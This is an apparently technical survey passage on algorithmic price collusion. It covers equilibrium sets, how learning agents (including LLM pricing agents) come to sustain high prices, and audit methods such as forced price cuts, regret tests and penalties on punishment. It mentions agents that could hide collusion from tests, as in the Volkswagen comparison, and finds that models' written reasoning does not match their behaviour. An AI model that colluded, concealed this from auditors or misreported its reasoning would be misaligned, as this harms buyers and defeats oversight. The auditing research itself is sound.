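In the simplest case, a program reads its rival's current price and matches it before any buyer arrives. In the two-price game, the rival can then choose only whether both charge High or both charge Low, so it charges High even at δ = 0. The matching program's owner would rather undercut a rival that has charged High, so matching sustains High prices only if the owner can't quickly change the program. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* lists this kind of commitment among the proposed explanations of algorithmic collusion, citing several earlier models.

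Programs that can read each other's code can also sustain High prices without future punishment. Suppose each seller's program charges High if the other program is identical to itself and Low otherwise. Two copies earn 4 each, and a seller that switches to any other program gets at most 2. An auditor who computed V* from the original payoff table would find High prices unsustainable at δ = 0.3 and look for a mistake in the data. The auditor should instead include such reactions in the stage game before computing V*.

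A shared vendor could also send each seller a private recommendation. Prokopovych and Smith analyse such messages for agents who see all past actions. They extend self-generation by replacing the prescribed actions with a probability distribution over combinations of actions. In one of their games, both agents get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −0.4. When δ is just below 0.5, no equilibrium with a public draw gives both agents more than 0.8.

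Now suppose a device privately tells both agents to cooperate in 80 percent of periods. In the rest, it tells one to defect and the other to cooperate, with each agent equally likely to be told to defect. At δ = 0.49, this construction gives each agent a payoff of about 0.93. An agent told to cooperate doesn't know whether its rival will defect. If the rival defects, the agent is compensated with a future payoff of 1.6, which it would lose by defecting too. If the rival cooperates, the promised future payoff is too small to deter defection. Because the agent can't tell these cases apart, the excess deterrence in the first makes up for the shortfall in the second. A public draw would reveal which case the agent was in, so the excess could no longer offset the shortfall.

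Private messages don't always help agents collude. In the two-price game, the argument from total profit still rules out High prices when δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.5, private messages support fewer profiles than a public draw does. They can't sustain those between (4, 4) and (5, 2), because the agents have no shared record of which equilibrium the device selected. But if a vendor could be sending private recommendations, the auditor can't rule anything out with the usual outer set and needs the algorithms that assume a mediator.

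The evidence on shared software is mixed. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software but not when only one did. A common vendor could explain this, but so could two separate programs learning to respond to each other. In Lee's experiments, sellers that were copies of one model didn't reliably earn more than sellers in mixed markets.

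Calzolari and colleagues tested something similar by pairing trained Q-learners with new partners. The index fell from about 0.75 to 0.40, then rose above 0.60 again within a few thousand periods. The index fell even though all the learners used the same algorithm and settings. Collusion depended mostly on features specific to each pair, so sharing an algorithm was not enough to give the learners a common plan.

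## When agents learn instead of best-responding

We compute V* by assuming that every agent best-responds after every history. A learning agent instead shifts towards actions that have earned it high payoffs so far, without ever working out a best response. It may stop shifting before it has found every action that would raise its payoff. So we need to know which payoff profiles in V* learners can reach, and whether they can settle on profiles outside it.

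### Strict equilibria hold learners in place

Suppose both sellers in the two-price game charge High if both charged High last period, and Low otherwise. At δ = 0.8 this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Against a rival that follows this rule, a Q-learner's exactly correct table would contain these values, which are discounted totals rather than averages.

| Last period's prices | Value of High | Value of Low |
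|---|---|---|
| Both High | 20 | 14 |
| Any other pair | 8 | 10 |

For example, undercutting after both charged High earns 6 now and 2 in every later period, which is worth 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 14. In each row, one price has a clearly higher value than the other, so small errors in the table don't change what the learner charges. As long as neither learner changes its prices, each faces a rival with a fixed rule, so its estimates move towards the correct values.

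*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. An equilibrium is strict if every deviation by a single agent, after any history, makes that agent worse off. It has finite recall if actions depend only on the last ℓ periods, for some fixed ℓ. Suppose all agents start with Q-tables close enough to the correct ones for a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium with finite recall. If the learning rates are small enough and fall over time, then with probability as close to 1 as we like, each agent's highest-valued action remains its equilibrium action forever.

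They prove a similar result for gradient-type learners, which keep a probability for each strategy and shift it towards strategies with higher estimated payoffs. These learners play the repeated game from the start many times, and each run continues for another period with probability δ. The learners converge to behaviour that matches the equilibrium after every history that occurs, but may differ after other histories because nothing corrects it there.

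Askenazi-Golan and colleagues adapt a folk theorem for agents with finite recall to find out how much of V* this covers. If δ is close enough to 1, strict equilibria with finite recall can approximate, as closely as we like, every feasible payoff profile that gives each agent more than its pure minmax, which is its minmax payoff when rivals don't randomize. Patient learners can therefore reach nearly everything in V*. The results also hold with noisy public signals if the equilibrium is still strict and has finite recall.

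But the theorem is local, meaning it assumes that the learners start near the equilibrium. It shows that they would probably stay there, not that they would find it. Low prices forever is also a strict equilibrium, and it attracts nearby learners too. It remains an open question how large each equilibrium's basin of attraction is, meaning the set of starting points from which learners end up there. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that algorithmic collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning", which is more than a local result can support. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners with δ = 0.35, for example, colluded far less than threats would have allowed.

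### What strictness leaves out

At δ = 0.5, each price has a value of 8 after both sellers charged High. The rule is still an equilibrium but no longer a strict one, so the slightest error in an estimate can make a learner undercut.

No other rule solves this problem. To strictly prefer High, a seller must expect more than 4 per period from the next period on. The two sellers cannot both expect that much, and the earlier argument from the market's total profit then rules out any High prices. So at δ = 0.5 the only strict equilibrium payoff is (2, 2), although V* is the full four-sided region. At δ = 0.51 undercutting yields 3.96 instead of 4, so the simple rule is strict again.

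Many corners of V* have the same weakness in other games. At any corner that doesn't come from repeating one combination of actions, at least one agent is indifferent between complying and deviating. In the market of two unequal firms at δ = 0.3, at least one firm is indifferent at each of the six corners. The theorem doesn't cover such corners, though learners may settle at nearby points where complying gives a slightly higher payoff than deviating. For patient agents, the difference between these points and the corners is negligible. It matters when δ is near a threshold at which V* jumps, because the profiles that learners can reach may then be a small part of the computed set.

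### Which equilibrium learning selects

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies a learning process that proceeds in long blocks of periods. The long-run outcome doesn't depend on where the process starts.

1. Each agent holds a belief about its rivals' strategies and plays a smoothed best response to it, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some probability.
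2. At the end of the block, the agent may test whether its rivals' play fits the belief.
3. If the test rejects the belief, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent still replaces it with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small positive number, V is the payoff the agent expects and f is an increasing function. Agents with higher payoffs therefore explore less.
4. The agent switches to a smoothed best response to its current belief.

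As ξ approaches zero, exploration and testing errors become rare, and the process spends almost all its time in a few states, called stochastically stable states. Wang and Wu prove that the agents play an approximate equilibrium in each of these states. If all agents share the same f, the process selects the outcomes with the highest minimum payoff among those in which every agent's belief is nearly correct.

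In the two-price game at δ = 0.8, suppose f returns the average payoff and ξ is 0.1. An agent whose belief has passed the test still explores with probability 0.01 at (2, 2), but with probability only 0.0001 at (4, 4). At (5, 2), agent 1 almost never explores, but agent 2 explores as often as it would at (2, 2), so the arrangement soon ends. As ξ falls, the ratios between these probabilities grow without limit, and the agents spend nearly all their time at (4, 4).

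Wang and Wu apply this to Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce. Suppose some combination of outputs gives every firm more than it earns in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough periods and observe each other's outputs accurately enough, suitable learning parameters make every stochastically stable outcome collusive. Even the firm with the lowest profit earns more than the lowest Nash profit. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the best equal split. A longer memory never lowers the minimum payoff that the process selects, as measured by the agents' own beliefs.

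The result depends on the rule that agents explore less when their payoffs are high. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners instead explored less over time, regardless of what they earned. Wang and Wu's agents must also know the game's payoffs, start and end their blocks together, and be able to restart play. The theorem therefore shows that one kind of learning leads to collusion from almost any starting point, but a typical pricing program may not learn this way.

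Owners could also compete by choosing f to make their agents harder to satisfy. An agent whose f gives lower values explores more readily, and the process then favours equilibria that give that agent a higher payoff.

Ordinary Q-learners can settle on rules that are not quite equilibria. In a simple market, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful ones learned "win-stay lose-shift", which repeats a price that did well and switches after one that did badly. In the two-price game, this means charging High if both sellers charged the same price last period, and Low otherwise. A seller that undercuts gains 2 today and loses 2 tomorrow, when both charge Low. Because tomorrow counts for less, undercutting is profitable at every δ below 1. But at δ = 0.8, doing it once raises the seller's average only from 4 to 4.08, a gain small enough that a learner could easily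 miss it.

### Agents that overlook small gains

We can build such oversights into the computation. Suppose agents ignore any gain of at most ε, measured in the same units as average payoffs. The incentive condition becomes

δ(w_i − P_i(W)) ≥ (1 − δ) h_i(a) − ε for every agent i.

With ε = 0 this is the original condition. A positive ε can make a large difference. At δ = 0.45, V* in the two-price game contains only (2, 2). Suppose both sellers plan to charge High until one of them undercuts, and Low forever after. Following the plan yields 4, while undercutting yields 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 2 = 4.2. Sellers that overlook a gain of 0.2, or 5 percent, will therefore hold High prices and earn (4, 4).

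The next table gives the gain that sellers must overlook to hold High prices with this plan.

| δ | Average payoff from undercutting | Gain overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 4.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 4.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 4.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 4.80 | 0.80 |

Just below the threshold of 0.5, agents only have to overlook a tiny gain from deviating to restore everything that V* excludes. Wang and Wu's process selects among approximate equilibria, so it could also select High prices just below the threshold.

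We need to specify whether ε limits the gain from one departure or from a whole series of them. At δ = 0.45, suppose that a seller who undercuts must charge High for one period while its rival charges Low, after which both return to High. If the seller refuses, the punishment starts again. The punished seller averages 0.45 × 4 = 1.8. Undercutting once yields 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 1.8 = 4.11 instead of 4, and refusing the punishment once yields 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1.8 = 1.91 instead of 1.8. Each departure gains 0.11, so ε = 0.11 is large enough if ε limits the gain from a single departure.

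But a seller who undercuts and then refuses the punishment forever still averages 4.2. When ε is above zero, checking single departures does not rule out larger gains from longer deviations, because gains of up to ε each can add up to as much as ε/(1 − δ), which here is 0.11/0.55 = 0.2.

The algorithms need little change. In the linear programs, ε only lowers the right-hand side of the incentive condition. The modified operator is still monotone, so the outer and inner approximations work as before. If a profile lies outside the outer set computed with ε, any strategies that produce it would let some agent gain more than ε from a single departure after some history. An auditor could raise ε step by step and report the smallest value at which the outer set contains the observed profits. This would show how large the agents' mistakes must be for threats alone to explain those profits.

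### High prices because nobody tried undercutting

Some learners miss much larger gains. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) present evidence that apparent collusion can result from too little exploration, and that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove that such mistakes can become permanent.

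Their Q-learners remember last period's prices. They experiment for a fixed number of periods, drawing prices at random but favouring those with higher entries. After that, they always charge the price with the highest entry. All entries start at zero. If both sellers in the two-price game happen to charge High throughout the experimentation phase, the entry for High after mutual High grows, while the entry for Low in that situation stays at zero. Neither seller has learned that undercutting is profitable, and neither experiments any more, so both charge High forever.

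Chica and colleagues calculate how likely this path is. With two prices and a constant learning rate α, a seller charges High in period t of the path with probability at least

1/(1 + e^(−y_t/β)), where y_t = [π/(1 − δ)] × [1 − (1 − α(1 − δ))^(t − 2)] for t ≥ 2, and y_1 = 0.

Here π is the profit when both charge High, and β controls how randomly the sellers choose. With δ = 0.45, α = 0.5, β = 1 and ten periods of experimentation, multiplying these probabilities over both sellers and all ten periods gives about 4.3 percent. The chance of ending at High prices forever is higher, since other paths also lead there. The sellers can also lock in Low prices in the same way, with a probability of at least 1.2 percent based on a single path.

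At δ = 0.45, permanent High prices lie outside V*, and a small ε can't account for them. In the extreme case, which Chica and colleagues call naive collusion, the agents learn to charge High whatever happened last period. A seller who always undercut such a rival would earn 6 instead of 4 in every period. Naive collusion is an equilibrium only if the high price is a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game.

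A real threat can also support the same price path. Chica and colleagues give conditions under which the learned table contains a grim trigger, the rule that answers any price cut with a return to the one-period equilibrium. An auditor who can read the tables can tell whether the threat exists, but one who sees only constant High prices needs the kind of test described in the next section.

Learners that explore more are more likely to discover undercutting. Abada and colleagues find that seemingly collusive Q-learners price more competitively when they explore more thoroughly. Chica and colleagues cite simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which algorithms priced competitively if they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. But Calvano and colleagues' learners trained for hundreds of thousands of periods and retaliated against price cuts, so their high prices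 are unlikely to result from ignorance of undercutting.

### Learners that move together by accident

Learners can also keep prices high without converging. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies Q-learners with no memory of past prices. In the two-price game, such a learner stores only two Q-values, one for High and one for Low. It cannot punish a price cut because it cannot condition its choice on its rival's past prices.

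While both sellers charge High, each learns that High is worth about 4 per period. An occasional experiment with Low earns 6, which raises the estimate for Low. Eventually one seller switches to Low, and the other soon follows. Both now earn 2, and their estimates for Low fall quickly because they charge it almost every period. They rarely charge High, so their estimates for High barely change. Soon High looks better again and both return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

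Their family of games has a parameter g, between 1 and 2, which measures how attractive mutual restraint is. Learners that start with identical estimates can keep cooperating if their exploration rate, the probability of choosing at random in a given period, is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

Rescaling the payoffs of the two-price game gives g = 4/3, so the threshold is about 0.29. At an exploration rate of 0.1, the formulas imply that High has the higher estimate about 94 percent of the time and that each seller earns about 3.79 on average.

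The threshold and these figures don't depend on δ, so two such learners could earn 3.79 each even at δ = 0.45, where V* contains only (2, 2). Some starting estimates lead to Low prices instead. The formulas come from an approximation in which updates are tiny and frequent, but Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations of the original algorithm show the same cycles when g is large. The effect disappears if the learners update the estimates for all actions at the same speed.

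### A learner paired with a fixed rule

The result by Collina, Roth and colleagues mentioned at the start needs only one of the sellers to be a learner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) models two sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to make. Buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. If the sellers competed for only one period, the price would fall almost to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that over a long run it earns almost as much as it would have by charging the best fixed price against its rival's actual prices.

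Suppose the rival draws its prices from a fixed distribution in which the price exceeds p with probability 1/(ep) for every p from 1/e, about 0.37, up to 1, where e is about 2.718. With the remaining probability of 1/e, the rival charges 1. A learner that charges just under p then makes a sale with probability 1/(ep), so it averages 1/e whatever p it chooses. If the rival adjusts the probabilities slightly, a price just below 1 becomes the learner's best choice, and the learner settles there. The rival then makes the sale unless it charges 1, and it also averages 1/e.

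Buyers therefore pay 2/e, or about 0.74, on average when the monopoly price is 1. Numerical results by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that prices stay at or above this level. Their theorem covers any no-regret algorithm for the first seller and any policy for the second that earns at least as much as random pricing, but it guarantees only that prices are at least a small constant fraction of the monopoly price.

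Neither program contains a threat, but the rival has a reason not to undercut persistently. If it did, lower prices would become more profitable for the learner, which would then lower its own price. This reaction is enforcement in the sense that it makes undercutting unprofitable, even though the learner is only trying to increase its own profit.

If δ is at least 0.5, V* contains the profile in which each seller earns 0.37, since these sellers could sustain it by threatening a price war. An auditor who knew only the profits would therefore judge them sustainable and might wrongly conclude that each seller had learned to punish the other.

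*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that a regulator can catch the second seller by testing both sellers for calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by replacing every use of one price with another. In the example, the second seller fails the test because it could have replaced each of its prices with one just below the learner's and earned nearly 1 instead of 0.37. The learner passes. High prices cannot last if both sellers pass.

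The simpler no-regret guarantee is too weak for such a test, because two sellers can both satisfy it and still charge high prices. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use one of the common no-regret algorithms that favour whichever price would have done best so far.

### What V* still limits

In the two-price game, a seller earns 2 more by charging Low than High whatever the rival does, so every period at High adds 2 to the seller's regret. A no-regret learner must charge Low almost always, at every δ. Two such learners end up earning (2, 2) even at δ = 0.8, where V* contains (4, 4). Q-learners can end up earning (4, 4) even at δ = 0.45, where V* doesn't contain it. An auditor who doesn't know how the agents learn can't treat V* as a prediction of their profits or as an upper bound on them.

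V* does limit Q-learners whose tables are correct. Suppose two Q-learners with a memory have stopped changing, and every entry in both tables is correct, including those for price cuts that neither has made recently. Each learner's rule is then a best response to the other's after every history, so the rules form a subgame-perfect equilibrium and the profits belong to V*. If two Q-learners with a memory settle on profits outside V*, at least one entry in their tables must therefore be wrong.

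This gives owners a reason to intervene. An owner whose agent has locked in High prices at δ = 0.45 could cut its price and earn 6 instead of 4 in that period. If the rival has learned naive collusion, the gain would continue until the rival's table changed. Profits outside V* are therefore fragile when owners test alternatives, and an auditor could ask whether owners do this.

Owners who test only a few alternatives may still preserve high prices. In Compte's model, each owner can add a fixed bonus to its Q-learner's estimate for the cooperative action, and chooses the bonus that earns the most given its rival's choice. A rival's ordinary Q-learner would learn to exploit a very large bonus, but a moderate one can help both learners return to cooperation after a breakdown, so neither owner wants to remove it. In the duopoly from Calvano and colleagues, learners with such bonuses and no memory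 mostly charged more than the Nash price. Compte warns that outsiders may find these bonuses hard to detect.

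## Testing whether threats hold up the outcome

Threats could support any outcome in V*. To find out whether they do support a given outcome, an auditor has to learn what the sellers would do after a price cut. Stable prices don't reveal that, and correlations in past prices are weak evidence. If a seller's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, it may be punishing price cuts, but a seller that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does. Tran and Yu found such a correlation for a language-model agent they had told to consider only the current period.

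### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu's audit produces the missing price cut by experiment.

1. Let the agents play until prices settle, then copy the whole market, including each agent's history and notes.
2. In the copy, replace one agent's price for a single period, either with its one-period best response or with a price 10 percent lower.
3. Let both versions continue with the same random seeds, so that the agents make the same random choices until the cut changes what they see.
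4. Compare the rival's prices and the deviating agent's profits across the two versions.

For example, suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the audit forces one of them down to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, a response of 1 per unit.

To check the pairing, Tran and Yu also ran copies without any cut. With a model on their own servers, 94 to 98 percent of the rival's choices were identical in the two versions. Through OpenAI's interface, where seeds work only approximately, 23 to 45 percent were identical. The lower match rate makes the measurements noisier but doesn't bias them.

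They count a response to a price cut as enforcement if the rival responds more strongly than a seller maximising its current profit would, and the cut leaves the deviating agent worse off. Neither condition is enough alone. In the example market, if one of two sellers charging 2.00 cuts its price to 1.80, the other's most profitable price for the current period falls by about 0.07, or 0.37 per unit of the cut, so some response is normal even without punishment. Near the Nash price, a cut loses money even if nobody responds.

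### Controls

Tran and Yu used placebos, which are agents that cannot be colluding, in a second market. Two agents there know an asset's value and earn less per unit the more aggressively they trade. Ordinary Q-learners reached 0.86 on a scale from competition (0) to a cartel (1). The placebos were Q-learners that ignored the future, so punishment could not deter them, yet they scored even higher, at 1.24. In the forced-deviation test, the forward-looking learners didn't respond to the deviation, and deviating was profitable. Their restraint came from a learning error. Random noise sometimes made aggressive trades look bad, and the learners stopped trying them.

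Another control is to change the currency unit. Multiplying all costs and prices by ten leaves the real market unchanged, so every equilibrium keeps its relative position between the Nash and monopoly prices. If an agent's position moves, its pricing rule depends on the numerical values themselves. One trained agent always charged its cost plus 0.50, which is close to the Nash price in the original currency. With costs and prices ten times higher, the Nash markup is 4.73, but the agent still added about 0.50.

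The audit also has to detect punishment by agents that are known to punish. Tran and Yu told one language model to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut by charging the Nash price for one period. After a cut from 1.925 to 1.662, this rule requires a drop to 1.473, which is 1.72 times the cut, and they measured exactly that response. Q-learners in the pricing market cut their price by 1.3 times the deviating agent's cut, and the deviation lost money. This confirms Calvano and colleagues' finding that such learners retaliate.

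### Equal profits, with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earned high profits more likely. They varied the rival the model faced in training, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters. In the next table, profits and gains are in units of one period's Nash profit. The last column covers the period of the cut and the next eight, with δ = 0.95.

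| Training rival | Price | Profit | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| One that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| One that cheats (first of nine runs) | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Because the copying rival never cut its price first, the agent learned that its own price cuts were unprofitable but had no chance to learn how to respond to a rival's. When two such agents meet, either could undercut the other without retaliation.

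The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half of the periods. It stopped undercutting for ten periods if the agent responded with a price war, defined as a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheating price. A price war would have been profitable, but the agents started only 5 to 23 of them per run, in about 40,000 responses to cheating. They learned instead to copy the rival's last price, which was immediately profitable because the rival then returned to the monopoly price. When two copies of the agent play each other, this copying works as a threat.

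The copies did not reliably enforce high prices. In seven of the nine runs, they settled at a price of 2.00 and matched a 10 percent cut in full, but the cut lost money in only four of those seven, and only narrowly in two of the four. In the remaining two of the nine, the copies drove prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the 95 percent interval for the share of runs in which the copies enforce high prices extends from 14 to 79 percent.

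The demand function shows why enforcement is so weak. Suppose both sellers charge 2.00 and each copies the other's last price. If one cuts its price, the two then take turns charging the lower price. The seller that cut first gains in one period and loses in the next, when it returns to 2.00 and its rival charges the lower price.

| Size of cut | Gain in the first period | Loss in the next period | δ at which copying deters the cut |
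|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.08 | None |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.21 | None |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Small price cuts are profitable at any discount factor because 2.00 is above the monopoly price of 1.925. Tran and Yu's measurements agree with this, since cuts of 2 and 5 percent were profitable and only the 20 percent cuts lost money. The strategies are therefore not an equilibrium, even in the runs that count as enforced. An auditor who tried only a 20 percent cut would have overestimated how well the threat deters cuts.

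The test can also identify which seller enforces the price. Tran and Yu paired an agent trained against the copying rival with one trained against the cheating rival, and both charged 2.00. When the first agent cut its price, the second matched the cut, and the first lost 0.49. When the second agent cut its price, the first did not respond, and the second gained 0.40.

### What a single test can miss

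An agent may learn to carry out a threat in some situations but not in others. Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the agent's answers to cheating with a price war, and the agent then learned to wage one in all four runs. In the first run, they held two copies of the agent at the monopoly price and forced one to cut its price by 20 percent. The resulting price war cost that copy 3.95 Nash profits. When they held the copies at 2.00, where the pair normally settled, the rival only matched the cut, and the copy that deviated lost 0.74 Nash profits. In another run, a cut in period 3 started a price war, but the same cut in period 51 didn't.

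An auditor should therefore vary the size of the cut, the starting prices and the timing. A one-period test would also miss a strategy that punishes only repeated undercutting. One profitable cut shows that the strategies aren't an equilibrium, but a few unprofitable cuts don't prove that they are. A Q-learner is easier to examine because an auditor can check every one-shot deviation. With 15 prices and a memory of one period, each learner has 225 possible situations and 14 alternative prices in each, which makes 3,150 deviations to check.

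Hartline and colleagues object more generally to testing pricing algorithms on simulated inputs. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, and a seller could hide collusion from the test, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. Starting from a copy of the live market makes the inputs more realistic, but the auditor needs the seller's cooperation to make that copy. Without that cooperation, Tran and Yu suggest testing the agents in a replica of the market, or forcing price cuts in some real markets and comparing those markets with similar ones, which would be less precise.

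### Prompted models rarely punish

Of the nine language-model pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested without training or instructions to punish, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a rival's 10 percent cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would lower its price by only 0.37 for each unit of the rival's cut. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the Nash level. When Tran and Yu tested six open-weight models with their own prompt, prices above the Nash level mostly came from pricing rules that ignored the rival or depended on the currency unit.

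The agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to their behaviour. Several open-weight models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found no significant link across nine models between how accurately a model's reasoning described its pricing and how much it colluded. Written reasoning can therefore suggest which threats to test, but it can't establish that they exist.

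### How much a punisher's behaviour must change

Sivachandran and Paleja reason from theory that if agent j punishes agent i, then j must act differently after i defects than after i cooperates. They measure this difference by the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each action. The distance is 0 if j's action probabilities are the same in both cases and 1 if no action occurs in both.

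Let L be the average amount per period that i loses through the punishment, and let g_max and g_min be the highest and lowest payoffs in the stage game. Their lower bound is

TV ≥ L/(g_max − g_min).

The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that i defects and then, instead of following its punishment path, takes the same actions as if it had never defected.
2. It can't earn more this way than on the punishment path, because in a subgame-perfect equilibrium that path is its best reply. So it still loses at least L per period compared with never defecting.
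3. Its own actions are the same as they would have been without the defection, so the whole loss comes from the change in j's behaviour.
4. That change can lower i's expected payoff in any period by at most TV × (g_max − g_min). The product must therefore be at least L.

In the two-price game, permanent Low prices reduce a seller's payoff from 4 to 2, and payoffs range from 0 to 6, so the bound is 2/6, or about 0.33. The actual distance is 1, because the punisher switches from always charging High to always charging Low.

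The result assumes two agents with finitely many actions, a cooperative path without randomization, and fixed strategies. It also assumes that the punisher behaves the same way throughout the punishment. A program that checks only how a seller reacts to its rival's last price could miss a seller that waits one period before retaliating. If the program misclassifies up to a share α of the rival's actions as cooperation or defection, the bound falls by 2α.

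Under these assumptions, a distance of zero rules out punishment, but a large distance doesn't prove punishment because total variation (TV) doesn't measure how far the price moves. A seller that always lowers its price by one cent after a rival's cut has a distance of 1, the same as a seller that starts a price war. The auditor must also measure the size of the response, and must force some deviations if the market's records contain none.

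### A penalty for punishing

Sivachandran and Paleja also use the distance to train agents that don't punish. Their method, CURB, subtracts λ × TV from a Q-learner's reward in each period, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their theorem states that if

λ > (g_max − g_min)/(ε − 2α),

where ε is the lower bound on TV, then no equilibrium sustained by punishment survives as a resting point of learning.

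The proof has a gap because it compares the learner's whole rule with a different rule that would avoid the penalty, while a Q-learner only compares prices within its table. Once the learner's rule is fixed, the penalty is the same whichever price it charges next, so every entry in the table falls by the same amount. For the sellers from the previous section, who charge High only if both charged High last period, all four entries fall by 5 when δ = 0.8 and λ = 1. High is still better after both charge High, and Low is still better after any other pair of prices, so the learner keeps punishing.

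The method nevertheless worked in simulations, possibly because the program estimates TV from the last 500 periods, so the penalty changes as the agents learn. In the example market, the average collusion index was 0.88 without intervention and 0.003 with CURB at λ = 0.2. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly. The rest required a second component, which regularly adds invented experiences to the learner's data. In these experiences, the learner cuts its price and the rival doesn't respond. Without them, two learners might settle on the monopoly price because neither has learned that undercutting is profitable.

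Sivachandran and Paleja checked the result by forcing price cuts. Without the penalty, the rival followed the cut, and both prices recovered within a few periods. With the penalty alone at λ = 0.5, the rival didn't respond. CURB changes how agents learn, so it is a tool for the agents' designers. An auditor can use the same forced cuts to check whether it worked.

### Audits based on regret

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that doesn't look for threats at all. It tests whether each seller's prices were close to the best response to the demand it faced. The measure is calibrated regret,

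R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)],

where p_t is the seller's price in period t, u_t(p) is the profit it would have earned at price p given its rivals' actual prices, and σ is any rule that replaces each price with another.

For each period, the audit needs the seller's records of the probabilities with which its algorithm chose among prices, the price it charged and the quantity it sold. It also needs a plausible range for the seller's cost. Unlike the computation of V*, it doesn't need rivals' prices, a demand model or a discount factor.

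The auditor can use the probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller rarely charged. Suppose the seller charges 1.66 with probability 0.05 and sells to 40 percent of buyers when it does. The auditor records 0.4/0.05 = 8 for each period when the seller charges 1.66 and 0 for every other period, which averages out to the correct 0.4.

The original audit works only if the algorithm charges every price with some positive probability. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement by calculating the highest regret consistent with the data. Sellers still have an incentive to experiment, because a seller that always charges the Nash price of 1.473 gives the auditor no evidence about sales at lower prices. The auditor can't rule out that a price of 1.43 would have attracted every buyer and earned 0.43 instead of 0.22, so this seller can't pass even though it is competing.

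The guarantee also requires a great deal of data. For k prices, a highest price of 1, a minimum probability m for each price, a margin of error e and an error probability α, Hartline and colleagues show that

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k/e)² × (1/m + 1)²

periods are enough. With 15 prices, m = 0.01, e = 0.05 and α = 0.05, T is about 17 billion. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer periods may be enough in practice, but *Refined* acknowledges that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

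A seller that passes the audit has priced almost as if each period were the only one, for at least one plausible cost. Hartline and colleagues count a repeated-game equilibrium as collusive if sellers don't best-respond in each period, so high prices that are sustainable according to V* fail their audit. The next table shows the results of the three methods on Tran and Yu's trained pairs, with regret calculated from the true demand and cost.

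| Training rival | Price | V* at δ = 0.95 | Forced 10% cut | Regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | Sustainable | No punishment | 0.0002 |
| One that copies | 2.00 | Sustainable | No punishment | 0.104 |
| One that cheats | 2.00 | Sustainable | Enforced in four of nine runs | 0.104 |

V* doesn't distinguish any of these pairs. Regret separates the competitive pair from the two high-priced ones, and only the forced cut separates high prices with a threat from high prices without one. If the auditor wants to protect buyers, regret may be the more useful measure, since buyers pay 2.00 in both high-priced cases. The forced cut matters for choosing a remedy, because where no threat exists, showing the owners that undercutting is profitable may be enough.

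A seller that prices badly fails the regret test even if it isn't colluding. *Refined* considers this acceptable because a firm has little reason to use an algorithm that doesn't optimise. A colluding seller can also pass if its cost is uncertain. In the example market, regret at the monopoly price is 0.074 per period at the true cost of 1 but zero at a cost of 1.53, so the monopoly price passes if the auditor accepts any cost up to 1.6. *Refined* found the same problem with simulated Q-learners, whose regret looked low once the auditor allowed costs far above the true one.

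### Using V* to judge an observed response

A forced cut shows how strongly a rival responds, and the payoff table shows whether that response is strong enough. Let h be the deviating seller's gain in the period of the cut, and let ℓ_t be its loss t periods later, which is its profit in the original market minus its profit in the copy. The response deters the cut if

δℓ_1 + δ²ℓ_2 + δ³ℓ_3 + … ≥ h.

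V* limits how large the left side can be when the threat is credible. No equilibrium can give seller i less than its worst punishment payoff P_i, so the total loss is at most δ(w_i − P_i)/(1 − δ), where w_i is what the seller would have earned per period without the cut. This limit is another form of the incentive condition used to compute V*. An auditor should take P_i from the outer set so that the limit isn't too low.

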